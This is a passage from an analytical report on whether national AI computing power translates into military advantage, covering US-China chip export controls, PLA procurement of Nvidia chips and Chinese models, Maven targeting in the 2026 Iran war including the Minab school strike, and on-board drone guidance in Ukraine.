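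IAPS considers it nearly impossible for a seller to confirm where a chip is or who uses it once it is in China. IFP is more hopeful about building a location check into the chip. A trusted server would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia has left the country, but not what the chip is calculating. It also would not help with the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled.

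### Signs of a shortage

The clearest case of a Chinese company rationing a model because it lacked chips is Moonshot AI, which stopped taking new subscribers after it unveiled Kimi K3. But American companies have been short of chips too. IFP cites Larry Ellison of Oracle, who described a dinner with Nvidia's chief executive in 2024 as "begging for GPUs".

Prices are better evidence, because they reflect what every buyer is willing to pay. By the end of October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain under American controls, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. These prices are hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's judgment that only a fifth of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because companies don't pay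 so much if they have idle machines that would do the same job. Perhaps the idle chips are mostly old, scattered or held by owners who won't share them.

The price of an H200 server tripled over the same twelve months in which the United States went from banning exports of the chip to licensing them. Because the shortage worsened while US controls loosened, the controls alone don't easily explain it. Either demand grew much faster than supply, or something else was holding the chips back. The stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that it was the Chinese government.

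### Other reasons for the gap

Chinese officials told companies in July that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference, according to The Information. It reported that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. So for most of 2026, the Chinese government limited H200s in mainland China more tightly than the US government did.

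Beijing's decision to turn chips away makes the controls a weaker test of premise 3, because it cannot show whether another state could have withheld them. Premise 2 is less affected, since the shortage is real even if Beijing imposed it, and the tripled prices show that companies felt it. The controls may also have indirectly caused Beijing's policy. Washington has banned chip sales, allowed them, then banned and allowed them again, which gives Beijing good reason to want a supplier it controls and to accept a few years of scarcity while Huawei expands. That reason is strongest for the armed forces, which cannot rely on chips that an enemy might stop selling.

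Chinese companies also spend less than American ones. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, twenty times the value of the disputed H20 order. Even without controls, China would probably have had a smaller stock of chips than the United States. It is hard to say how much smaller, because companies spend less when they cannot buy the chips they want. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". More recently, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Orders of that size suggest that Chinese companies have the money and spend it on whatever chips the rules allow, as they did with the H20. Downing reports that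 these cards are also running short.

Better software could also make up for missing chips. Somala reports that DeepSeek's R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1 while performing similarly, and argues that a thirtyfold advantage in efficiency would more than offset having fifteen times less hardware. This overstates the benefit for two reasons. The 27-fold ratio comes from the two companies' list prices, which include profit margins. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could adopt them within months. A gain that both sides share does not narrow the American lead, though it does let China do more volume tasks.

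Distillation helps explain why Chinese models are good, but not how many copies China can run. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Distillation does save a developer some inference, because the stronger model generates the answers used for training on American chips.

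### Whether to sell

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to have the H200 rule relaxed. The company argues that a ban gives the Chinese market to Huawei, whereas sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and the software written for them. It also argues that the sales pay for research on the next generation of chips. Huang has also said that the Chinese military would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

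IFP replied in 2025 that Huawei could not take over the market soon because it had stockpiled parts for only about a million of its best chips, each with about 60% of an H100's inference performance. IFP also said that Nvidia can sell everything it makes, so each chip for China uses factory capacity that could have produced one for an American buyer. IAPS disputes the claim about the military. It sees no practical way to separate China's commercial customers from the PLA, and public records show PLA tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models.

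Neither supporters nor critics of chip sales to China predicted 2026 well. Nvidia got its licenses, but Beijing declined to become dependent on its chips, so the main benefit of selling did not appear. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, says national security is "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The critics had expected hundreds of thousands of H200s to strengthen Chinese AI within the year, but Chinese companies received perhaps a tenth of that. IFP's point about factory capacity has held up best. If the report from Hong Kong is right, 600,000 chips that American companies would have bought are sitting unused.

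In a war, the PLA can take over chips that China has bought, but if China only rents them, their owner can cut off access. A government that cared only about how many copies of a model the PLA could run in wartime might therefore prefer renting chips to China over selling them. In 2026 the United States first licensed sales and then restricted rentals.

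## Chinese military procurement records

The national stock of chips limits how much AI the PLA could run, but it doesn't show how much the PLA wants to run. The PLA's purchasing notices provide some evidence of that demand, and often name the task, the model and the chip. PLA units publish many of these notices to attract commercial companies that have never worked for the military.

### How researchers read the records

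The broadest study is *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, or invitations to bid, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger set of documents, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves.

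CSET's study defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include virtual reality equipment and smart manufacturing. It does not count requests by task, because many documents are vague or cover several tasks at once. The study therefore shows which tasks interest the PLA, but not what share of requests each task accounts for. Outsiders also cannot easily check the findings, because the documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually.

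WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, focused on hardware. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Nearly half of these requests were for Nvidia's A100 or A800.

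A procurement request shows only what a unit wanted. Some of WireScreen's records also show that a supplier agreed to deliver, but none confirms that the chips arrived, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Reuters also could not tell from an earlier review of papers, patents and tenders whether the PLA had stockpiled its Nvidia chips before the export controls began, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

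Public procurement records omit secret purchases and capture very little of the wider trade in restricted chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months. By comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, though the two figures cover different periods.

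### What the PLA wants from open-weight models

Open-weight models suit an army because they can run on machines disconnected from the internet. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers. In August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate several languages, extract key information, draft documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models on "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

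The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported more such requests in November, after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists several. In October 2024 the PLA wanted to run GLM models from Zhipu, a Beijing developer, on an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The committees also cite a request for a DeepSeek cyber range that contains the same two phrases as the Anhui notice, so the request and the notice may belong to one project.

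People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. They also did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Their report has a classified annex, so they may know more than they published.

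*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news summary of the same report, adds that the PLA has explored using Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models for programming and AI agents on isolated networks. The PLA thus has at least five families of Chinese models to choose from, so any limit on its use of AI is more likely to come from hardware, data, staff or model quality than from a lack of model weights.

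Many of these tasks involve a large volume of work. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA wants to collect and combine growing quantities of data to make decisions faster. Some units wanted software to predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. This partly supports premise 1, because the PLA itself expects to benefit from doing a lot of AI work. Propaganda also requires a large output, but Puri's simulations suggest that ten old data center chips are enough for a whole campaign.

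Cyber operations depend less on volume, since one successful break-in can be enough, so neither the PLA nor anyone else needs a national fleet of chips to carry them out. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered that model too dangerous for general release. The committees also describe an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks within days, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

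### The size of the hardware requests

The New York Times and McFaul and Bresnick describe several hardware requests. Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* adds a notice from the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* relays Business Insider's review of the PLA's purchasing website.

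| Date | Hardware | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Four servers with A100s | Password cracking | The New York Times |
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a rented supercomputer, with V100s or A100s available | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2025 | One server with eight H100s | AI and general computing | Exovera |
| May 2025 | Sixteen H100s | Modeling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
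| July 2025 | One server with H20s | Simulation | McFaul and Bresnick |
| 2025 | At least eight H20s, in each of three requests | Running the full DeepSeek-R1 | Neowin |
| 2025 | Four RTX 6000 graphics cards | A decision-support system that can run DeepSeek | Neowin |

The hardware in the three requests for R1 is close to the minimum needed to run the model. DeepSeek published R1's 671 billion weights in a format that uses one byte per weight, so they take up 671 gigabytes. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory, which leaves some room for caches, while eight H100s have only 640. This may be why the units asked for the H20, although it is much slower at computation than the H100.

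One such server can still translate about 23,000 documents of 750 words a day, since Yuan and Long's estimate for a machine with eight H100s works out to about 23 million tokens a day. That is plenty for one headquarters, but far too little to process all the messages a large country intercepts.

The sixteen H100s in the May 2025 request, by contrast, are more than the laboratory needed just to run its two models. DeepSeek-70B is presumably the smaller model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Meta's Llama. At two bytes per weight, it and Qwen-32B together take up about 204 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s. But training a model further by a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. The order would therefore suit a laboratory that wanted to adapt the larger model to its own radar and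 infrared data, though the request mentions only modeling.

Ten million core-hours is a fairly small order. A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour, so the total equals about 1,140 cores running for a year, which a dozen servers with about 100 cores each could provide. The supplier also had to be able to offer V100 or A100 GPUs, but McFaul and Bresnick do not say how many. The request is better evidence that the PLA rents computing power than of how many copies of a language model it could run.

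Even a generous estimate for all of WireScreen's requests is also small by national standards. If each of the 540 requests had been for sixteen chips as fast as an H100, they would total 8,640 H100e, about a tenth of the data center at Horinger. At OpenAI's efficiency, that many chips could run about 130,000 digital workers. The true figure is probably much lower, because the A100 is only about a third as fast as an H100 and suppliers did not fill every request.

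The PLA also buys Chinese hardware, which a search for Nvidia's products misses. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau (2025) identify 100 Trust, a private company, as the winner of one of the largest contracts. It sells machines with Huawei's Ascend chips, and its AI hardware contracts with the PLA and other defense customers are worth tens of millions of yuan. An eight-chip Nvidia H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in late 2025, so 50 million yuan would have bought about 200 chips. Ascend servers have different prices, but contracts of this value suggest hundreds of chips rather than tens of thousands.

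### Experiments, small needs or a shortage

Probasco and colleagues interpret the small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, as signs of experimentation and rapid prototyping. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Cheung and Lau counted dozens of notices that named DeepSeek over six months, on a website that posts about 25,000 notices a day. If the PLA is still finding out what works, the size of its orders is a poor guide to how many chips it would use in a war, because units may order many more servers after a successful trial.

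The PLA might also need only a few chips. A hundred headquarters with one eight-chip R1 server each would use 800 chips, a tiny part of the roughly 1.8 million H100e inside China. If the PLA wanted no more than that, a larger American stock of chips would give the United States no advantage in this kind of work, and premise 2 would be wrong for it. But the PLA's requests for AI agents and for systems that combine many streams of data suggest larger needs later. One copy of Kimi K3, for example, needs more memory than sixteen H100s have.

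WireScreen has the best evidence of a chip shortage. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, had more trouble getting chips after the 2022 and 2023 export controls. It failed to complete some purchases and readvertised them in another form. Costello told The New York Times that PLA buyers lowered some technical requirements and found new suppliers, including shell companies, and that adapting took them about a year. Military research institutes also rented more chips from commercial data centers. Procurement records often concealed American chips inside servers described as "domestic".

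Buyers probably would not go to this trouble if they had all the chips they wanted. But the shortage was of particular American chips on the open market, and China's internet companies owned hundreds of thousands of them. The government could have ordered a company to hand over a few thousand. Instead, the PLA considered bids from suppliers as small as one-person firms, which suggests either that its need was not urgent or that Beijing does not easily move chips from companies to the military. The shortage was a minor nuisance if the need was not urgent, but if chips are hard to move, the PLA can use far fewer in peacetime than the country has.

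Experimentation best explains the published requests, because it accounts for their short deadlines and varied tasks as well as the small orders. Some units were also short of chips. The lack of big public orders is only weak evidence against a large secret system. Big civilian projects do leave public traces. Reuters found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that use Nvidia's restricted chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). But an army has more reason than a company to keep such a project secret.

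### Whether the PLA relies on American chips

Nvidia has defended itself with Huang's claim that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, and it also told The New York Times that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". An Nvidia spokesman, John Rizzo, added that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA requested. In another statement, reported by Neowin, Nvidia said that nobody could use restricted products for military purposes without support, software and maintenance.

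The records show that the PLA has some interest in Nvidia's products, but not that it relies on them. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess how widely the PLA uses American chips, and many of the requests they read require Chinese technology. The New York Times notes that some units may want Nvidia chips to take them apart and look for weaknesses.

Huang's argument about reliability is strongest for future supplies, because chips the PLA already owns keep working after Washington bans further sales, although they become harder to repair and replace. Rizzo's comparison with systems of 100,000 chips is less convincing, because a headquarters can run R1 on eight chips. A company needs 100,000 to train a frontier model or serve hundreds of millions of people.

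Nvidia also dismissed the idea that the PLA depends on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The H100 and H20 requests with stated quantities in the table alone total 48 chips, and WireScreen counted 540 requests in all. Nobody outside China knows how many chips were delivered, so the number could still be a few dozen.

Nvidia is probably right that Chinese chips could cover the PLA's present needs. ChinaTalk estimates that China's domestic chips have about twenty times the computing power needed for surveillance, industrial and near-military uses combined. But this defense of Nvidia's sales also undermines the argument that inference compute limits military power. If the PLA already has enough chips for everything it wants to do, stopping Nvidia's sales would not reduce the number of AI model copies it runs.

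The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, 2026, is much closer to the view of Nvidia's critics. The commission, which Congress set up to study the security risks of trade with China, says Beijing is trying to evade export controls to get the chips its military modernization depends on. It calls the gap in computing power between the two countries "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*).

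That gap is in national computing power, and a country with a seventh of its rival's computing power may still give its army everything it asks for. The word "largely" is also hard to justify for 2026, when Beijing itself kept most H200s out of the mainland.

McFaul and Bresnick also argue that export controls would slow the PLA regardless of how many chips it buys. Chinese companies train their models on American chips and the PLA then adopts those models, so slowing the companies would slow the PLA. This is a good reason to restrict chips used for training, but it treats better weights as a source of military power. Deployment scale limits the PLA only if it lacks enough chips to run the models it already has.

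### Uses that need few chips, and doubts about DeepSeek

In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Bresnick favors stricter export controls but concedes that they would not hold back Chinese military AI "across the board". He says that running language models and combining sensor feeds require advanced computing, while several other applications, particularly in computer vision, do not necessarily need advanced chips. He describes the controls as a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time.

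Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA's procurement requests emphasized detecting American ships and submarines and also included face and gait recognition. Small, specialized programs can do much of this work on or near the sensor. The PLA also sought Nvidia's Jetson, a compact computer for robots, to use in a 33-pound robotic dog, but later withdrew the request.

Chinese military researchers are also trying to make language models smaller. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that researchers were using the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train specialized models that run locally (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026). If these models work well enough, the PLA could do more of its high-volume tasks without large data centers.

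PLA experts disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Cheung and Lau cite military researchers who credit it with reducing the need for computing power, and others who say it can run on drones. The full R1 cannot run on a small drone, and experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy accept that it is too large for small autonomous vehicles. They prefer V3, which they call more compact, but V3 has as many weights as R1 and differs mainly in answering without long reasoning. They may have meant a smaller model derived from it.

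The same experts warn that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Defense research institutes also found that DeepSeek's response times fluctuate and that its results are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress. They thought some of the tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

Extra chips could shorten delays caused by an overloaded server, but not those caused by jamming the link to it. They would help with poor target assignments only if the added computing caught the mistakes before an officer acted on them. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA values decision-support systems partly because they could compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Those officers may be the least able to notice when the model is wrong.

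## AI use in the wars in Iran and Ukraine

The PLA's orders show what it hopes to do with AI, while American, Russian and Ukrainian forces are already using AI in combat. In the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the United States used large models in data centers to help plan thousands of air strikes. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, small models inside drones and missiles steer the weapons without a connection to a data center.

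### How Maven helps find and strike targets

The data company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the main software with which American forces find targets and plan strikes. The Pentagon started the project behind it in 2017 because drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives an idea of the backlog: one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of images from the satellites of one company, Maxar. Maven divides the work into steps:

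1. The software collects drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer vision models, which recognize objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike the target, using their distance, fuel and time to strike.
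5. A user orders the strike in the same program and watches the result.

Large language models answer questions about this data, summarize reports and look for patterns among thousands of detections. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS says that computer vision made targeting ten times as fast and language models sped it up by another factor of five.

An army exercise in 2023 and 2024 provides better evidence, because about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. Claude, the Anthropic model later used in Maven, became available on Palantir's classified systems only in November 2024, so most of the reduction in staff came from combining data and from computer vision.

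### Where the models run and how much computing power they use

Maven's language models run in data centers. Palantir would host Claude in an environment approved for secret data, with support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to the companies' 2024 announcement on Business Wire. The Pentagon's shared cloud runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has told an appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is inside classified military networks, Newsday reported.

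Accounts differ on which AI model the US military used in Iran. CSIS names Claude. In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited a government version of xAI's Grok with helping Maven's users fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to The Debrief (2026). Stanley made the sworn statement to defend xAI's data center against a pollution lawsuit, which gave him a reason to stress Grok's importance. Both accounts could be true, since Maven can use more than one model.

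The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many chips Maven uses, but a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day, up 4,425% from the month before (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026). About 500 H100e could generate that many tokens at the efficiency Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, about 40 million tokens a day for each H100e. It would take about 25,000 chips at the much lower speed of the sixteen H200s that ran Kimi K3. Even 25,000 is less than 0.2% of the roughly 14 million H100e in the United States.

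The money involved is also small. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the peak day cost $100,000. At GPT-6 Astra's public price for output, it would have cost about $1 million, which is still less than the cost of a single cruise missile.

This is a serious problem for premise 2. The most heavily AI-assisted air campaign so far used no more language-model compute than a middle power could probably supply. The real requirement was higher, because the figure leaves out Maven's computer vision and demand must have peaked at times during the day. But it would have to be many times higher before the size of America's national stock of compute mattered.

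Stanley nevertheless worries about supply. "My biggest fear is, can we keep up?" he told a conference in May, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon can process secret data only on machines approved for that level of classification, and those are much scarcer than chips in general. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), submitted to Congress, describes a plan to build computing centers of three sizes. The last two columns of the table below convert the centers' power using OpenAI's 2025 figures of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e.

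| Planned center | Power | Approximate H100e | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 100 megawatts or more | 91,000 | 3.6 trillion |
| Regional | 10 megawatts or more | 9,100 | 360 billion |
| Tactical, in a movable container | up to 1 megawatt | 910 | 36 billion |

In theory, one of the largest containers could have handled Maven's peak day. The national centers are mainly for training large models on classified data, but they would also leave room for the growth the Pentagon expects. Maven had over 50,000 users in May and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and Stanley wants to extend AI tools to three million people. If use rose another 45-fold, it would reach about 900 billion tokens a day and need more than 20,000 H100e even at OpenAI's efficiency.

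### More targets than victory required

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the air campaign against Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. They struck 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Central Command claimed it could generate 1,000 targets an hour, according to legal scholars quoted in The Debrief. At that rate, it could have generated all 13,000 targets in 13 hours.

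According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Central Command's chief reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted" by July. But the war was not won, and in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

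Premise 1 is that military effect depends on how much AI work an actor does. This was probably true in the opening days of the war with Iran, when listing targets faster let the United States strike before Iran could move or hide its forces. Months later, the United States had few targets left to list, and running more copies of a model would not have reopened the strait. Listing targets is a volume task, and its value leveled off at an amount of AI work that the United States could easily supply.

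### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war in Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly. By November 26 the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. The known details come from officials who spoke to the press, mainly to Bloomberg. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) summarized Bloomberg's September account for Ukrainian readers.

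American intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the same findings, an analyst noticed and recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the administration, writes that Bloomberg's sources also blamed staff cuts.

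A lack of computing power does not explain any of this. A model could have spent a million tokens on each of the first day's 1,000 targets, comparing the old record with recent images and searching for signs of civilians. This would have taken a billion tokens, a twentieth of Maven's peak daily use, or about 25 H100e running for 24 hours. The United States could have run such a check many times over. Nobody had connected the analyst's note to the database, and staff relied on a check that Maven apparently was not performing.

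*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Verifying intelligence also means processing it in volume, so a military with plenty of chips could in principle make fewer mistakes than one with few. But Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request verification features and so do not get them.

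Speed may have made the error more likely. If one person needs an hour to review a target properly, 1,000 targets take 125 eight-hour shifts. If a military buys more chips to list targets faster but doesn't add reviewers, each target gets less attention. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the Minab strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

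### On-board models in Ukraine

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer near the target can drown out both signals. Even without jamming, a drone that flies low may lose its connection behind trees or buildings. This tends to happen in the last few hundred meters, when steering matters most.

An on-board model can take over at that point. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the model finds the same vehicle in each new image and steers toward it. Because the model runs on the drone, there is no link to jam. A larger model in a distant data center would be useless here because the drone could not reach it. Delay would also be a problem, because a drone flying at 30 meters a second covers 30 meters while it waits one second for an answer.

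In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) described similar software that helps drones and missiles navigate without satellite signals, recognize targets and correct their route under jamming, though it could not yet fully replace the operator. Russia has gone furthest toward removing the operator in some designs. On December 2, it struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia began developing such systems in 2023, and some of its designs can find, select and strike a target on their own.

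This takes very little computing by data center standards. Suppose a recognition model has 10 million weights and performs 30 billion operations on each image. At 30 images a second, it needs about a trillion operations a second, or 1/2,000 of an H100's rated speed. A million drones running the model at once would do as much arithmetic as 500 H100s.

The chip must also be cheap. Stanley told Congress that Ukraine's model of war relies on millions of drones a year, many of which cost less than $1,000. Whether a guidance module is worth adding depends on a simple comparison:

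hit rate with guidance ÷ hit rate without > 1 + (price of module ÷ price of drone)

If a guidance module costs $200 and the drone $1,000, the module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth. In a hypothetical case where jamming cuts a piloted drone's hit rate to one in ten and guidance raises it to three in ten, the cost per hit falls from $10,000 to $4,000. Reports of individual strikes show that autonomous guidance is in use, but not how often it hits. Measuring that requires comparing the same type of drone with and without guidance, under the same jamming.

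On-board models are the strongest counterexample to premise 2. The amount of AI work grows with the number of drones, but each drone carries its own chip. Factories, explosives and trained crews limit that number long before data center chips do. In August President Zelensky called for Ukraine to increase its long-range strikes from about 300 drones a day to 1,000, according to Kryzhanivska. Meeting that goal requires more airframes and engines, but no H100s. Export controls on data center chips would not restrict this kind of AI, and a government could hardly ration small processors that are also used in ordinary electronics.

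On-board AI is only one way to overcome jamming. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian countermeasures, and researchers attribute this to better satellite guidance, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). If improved receivers and antennas can restore the satellite signal, an AI model that works without it offers less of an advantage.

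### Large computers behind small models

Defenders of the argument about computing power reply that a drone's model does only the last part of the job, after someone has found the target, decided that it is worth attacking and chosen a route around air defenses. An army that combines thousands of sensor feeds can send its drones to better targets than one that sends them out to search. Stanley describes American plans to analyze large amounts of training and combat footage with "advanced compute" and to use the results to coordinate large drone swarms.

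Large computers also support Ukraine's war effort. American forces in Europe host a version of the Pentagon's War Data Platform that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to organize weapons deliveries and training for Ukraine. A small state with a powerful ally may therefore need few data center chips of its own, though it then depends on the ally's goodwill.

Retraining is a weaker part of the reply. Recognition models do need new examples as the enemy changes its vehicles, camouflage and decoys. Analysts think Russia has recently flown attack drones in daylight, when they are less effective, partly to train and calibrate autonomous systems, according to Kryzhanivska. The Pentagon plans to use its regional centers to adapt models to local equipment and dialects. But for a model as small as the one in the example above, the calculation takes little hardware:

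- Training takes about three times as many operations per image as running the model, or 90 billion.
- A hundred passes through a million images therefore take 9 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- An H100 working at 15% of its rated speed finishes in about eight hours.

An army could retrain such a model every night on one chip, though more chips would help it test many designs or use a large model to label the footage. Collecting and labeling the million images is much harder than retraining, and it favors the side with more combat experience.

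The reply is stronger for planning and data fusion, because each added sensor produces more data. But Maven's peak use suggests that even these tasks need hundreds or thousands of data center chips, not millions. Premise 2 is most plausible for a future in which many AI agents plan continuously for every unit in an army. Neither war has yet shown AI use on that scale.

### Separating AI from other causes

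The United States struck Iran with a large fleet of aircraft, plentiful missiles and Israeli help. O'Connor points out that it also had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where it had no comparable AI and did not win decisively. To isolate Maven's effect, we would need to know how the same forces would have fought without it. The closest comparison is the tenfold increase in strikes that CSIS reports, but more aircraft or a better-prepared target list could also have contributed to that increase.

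Official statements are a poor substitute for independent evidence. Stanley testified at one point that AI tools had turned targeting from "days into seconds" and at another that they had cut it from "weeks to hours." The two claims may refer to different steps, but the testimony does not explain them. Stanley was also asking Congress to support more spending. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of Maven's output in Iran. Secrecy likely skews the record in AI's favor, because officials can publicize a fast day of strikes and withhold an investigation into strikes that went wrong.

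Russia and Ukraine both use autonomous guidance, so comparing the two sides cannot isolate its effect. Both also chose it from a limited range of options. Epoch AI counts them among the countries outside the United States and China, which together received 18% of recent AI computing power. With more chips, they might have relied more on large models, and a state with many chips might combine large models with on-board AI. The war is good evidence that on-board AI is useful to an army with little computing power, but it cannot show how such an army would fare against an opponent with both on-board AI and far more data centers.

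Iran's resistance may show that a huge difference in computing power did not decide the war. It may also be that Iran would have resisted more effectively if the United States had planned its strikes more slowly. The number of targets struck is not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

### Data centers as wartime targets

Early in the Iran war, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS said the strikes disrupted power and damaged buildings, and that water used to fight the fires caused more damage. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data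 hub in Bahrain* (2026). The United States in turn attacked an Iranian data center, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*.

Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS's Bahrain region was still offline in September and that the company had given up on recovering data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had moved their work to other regions.

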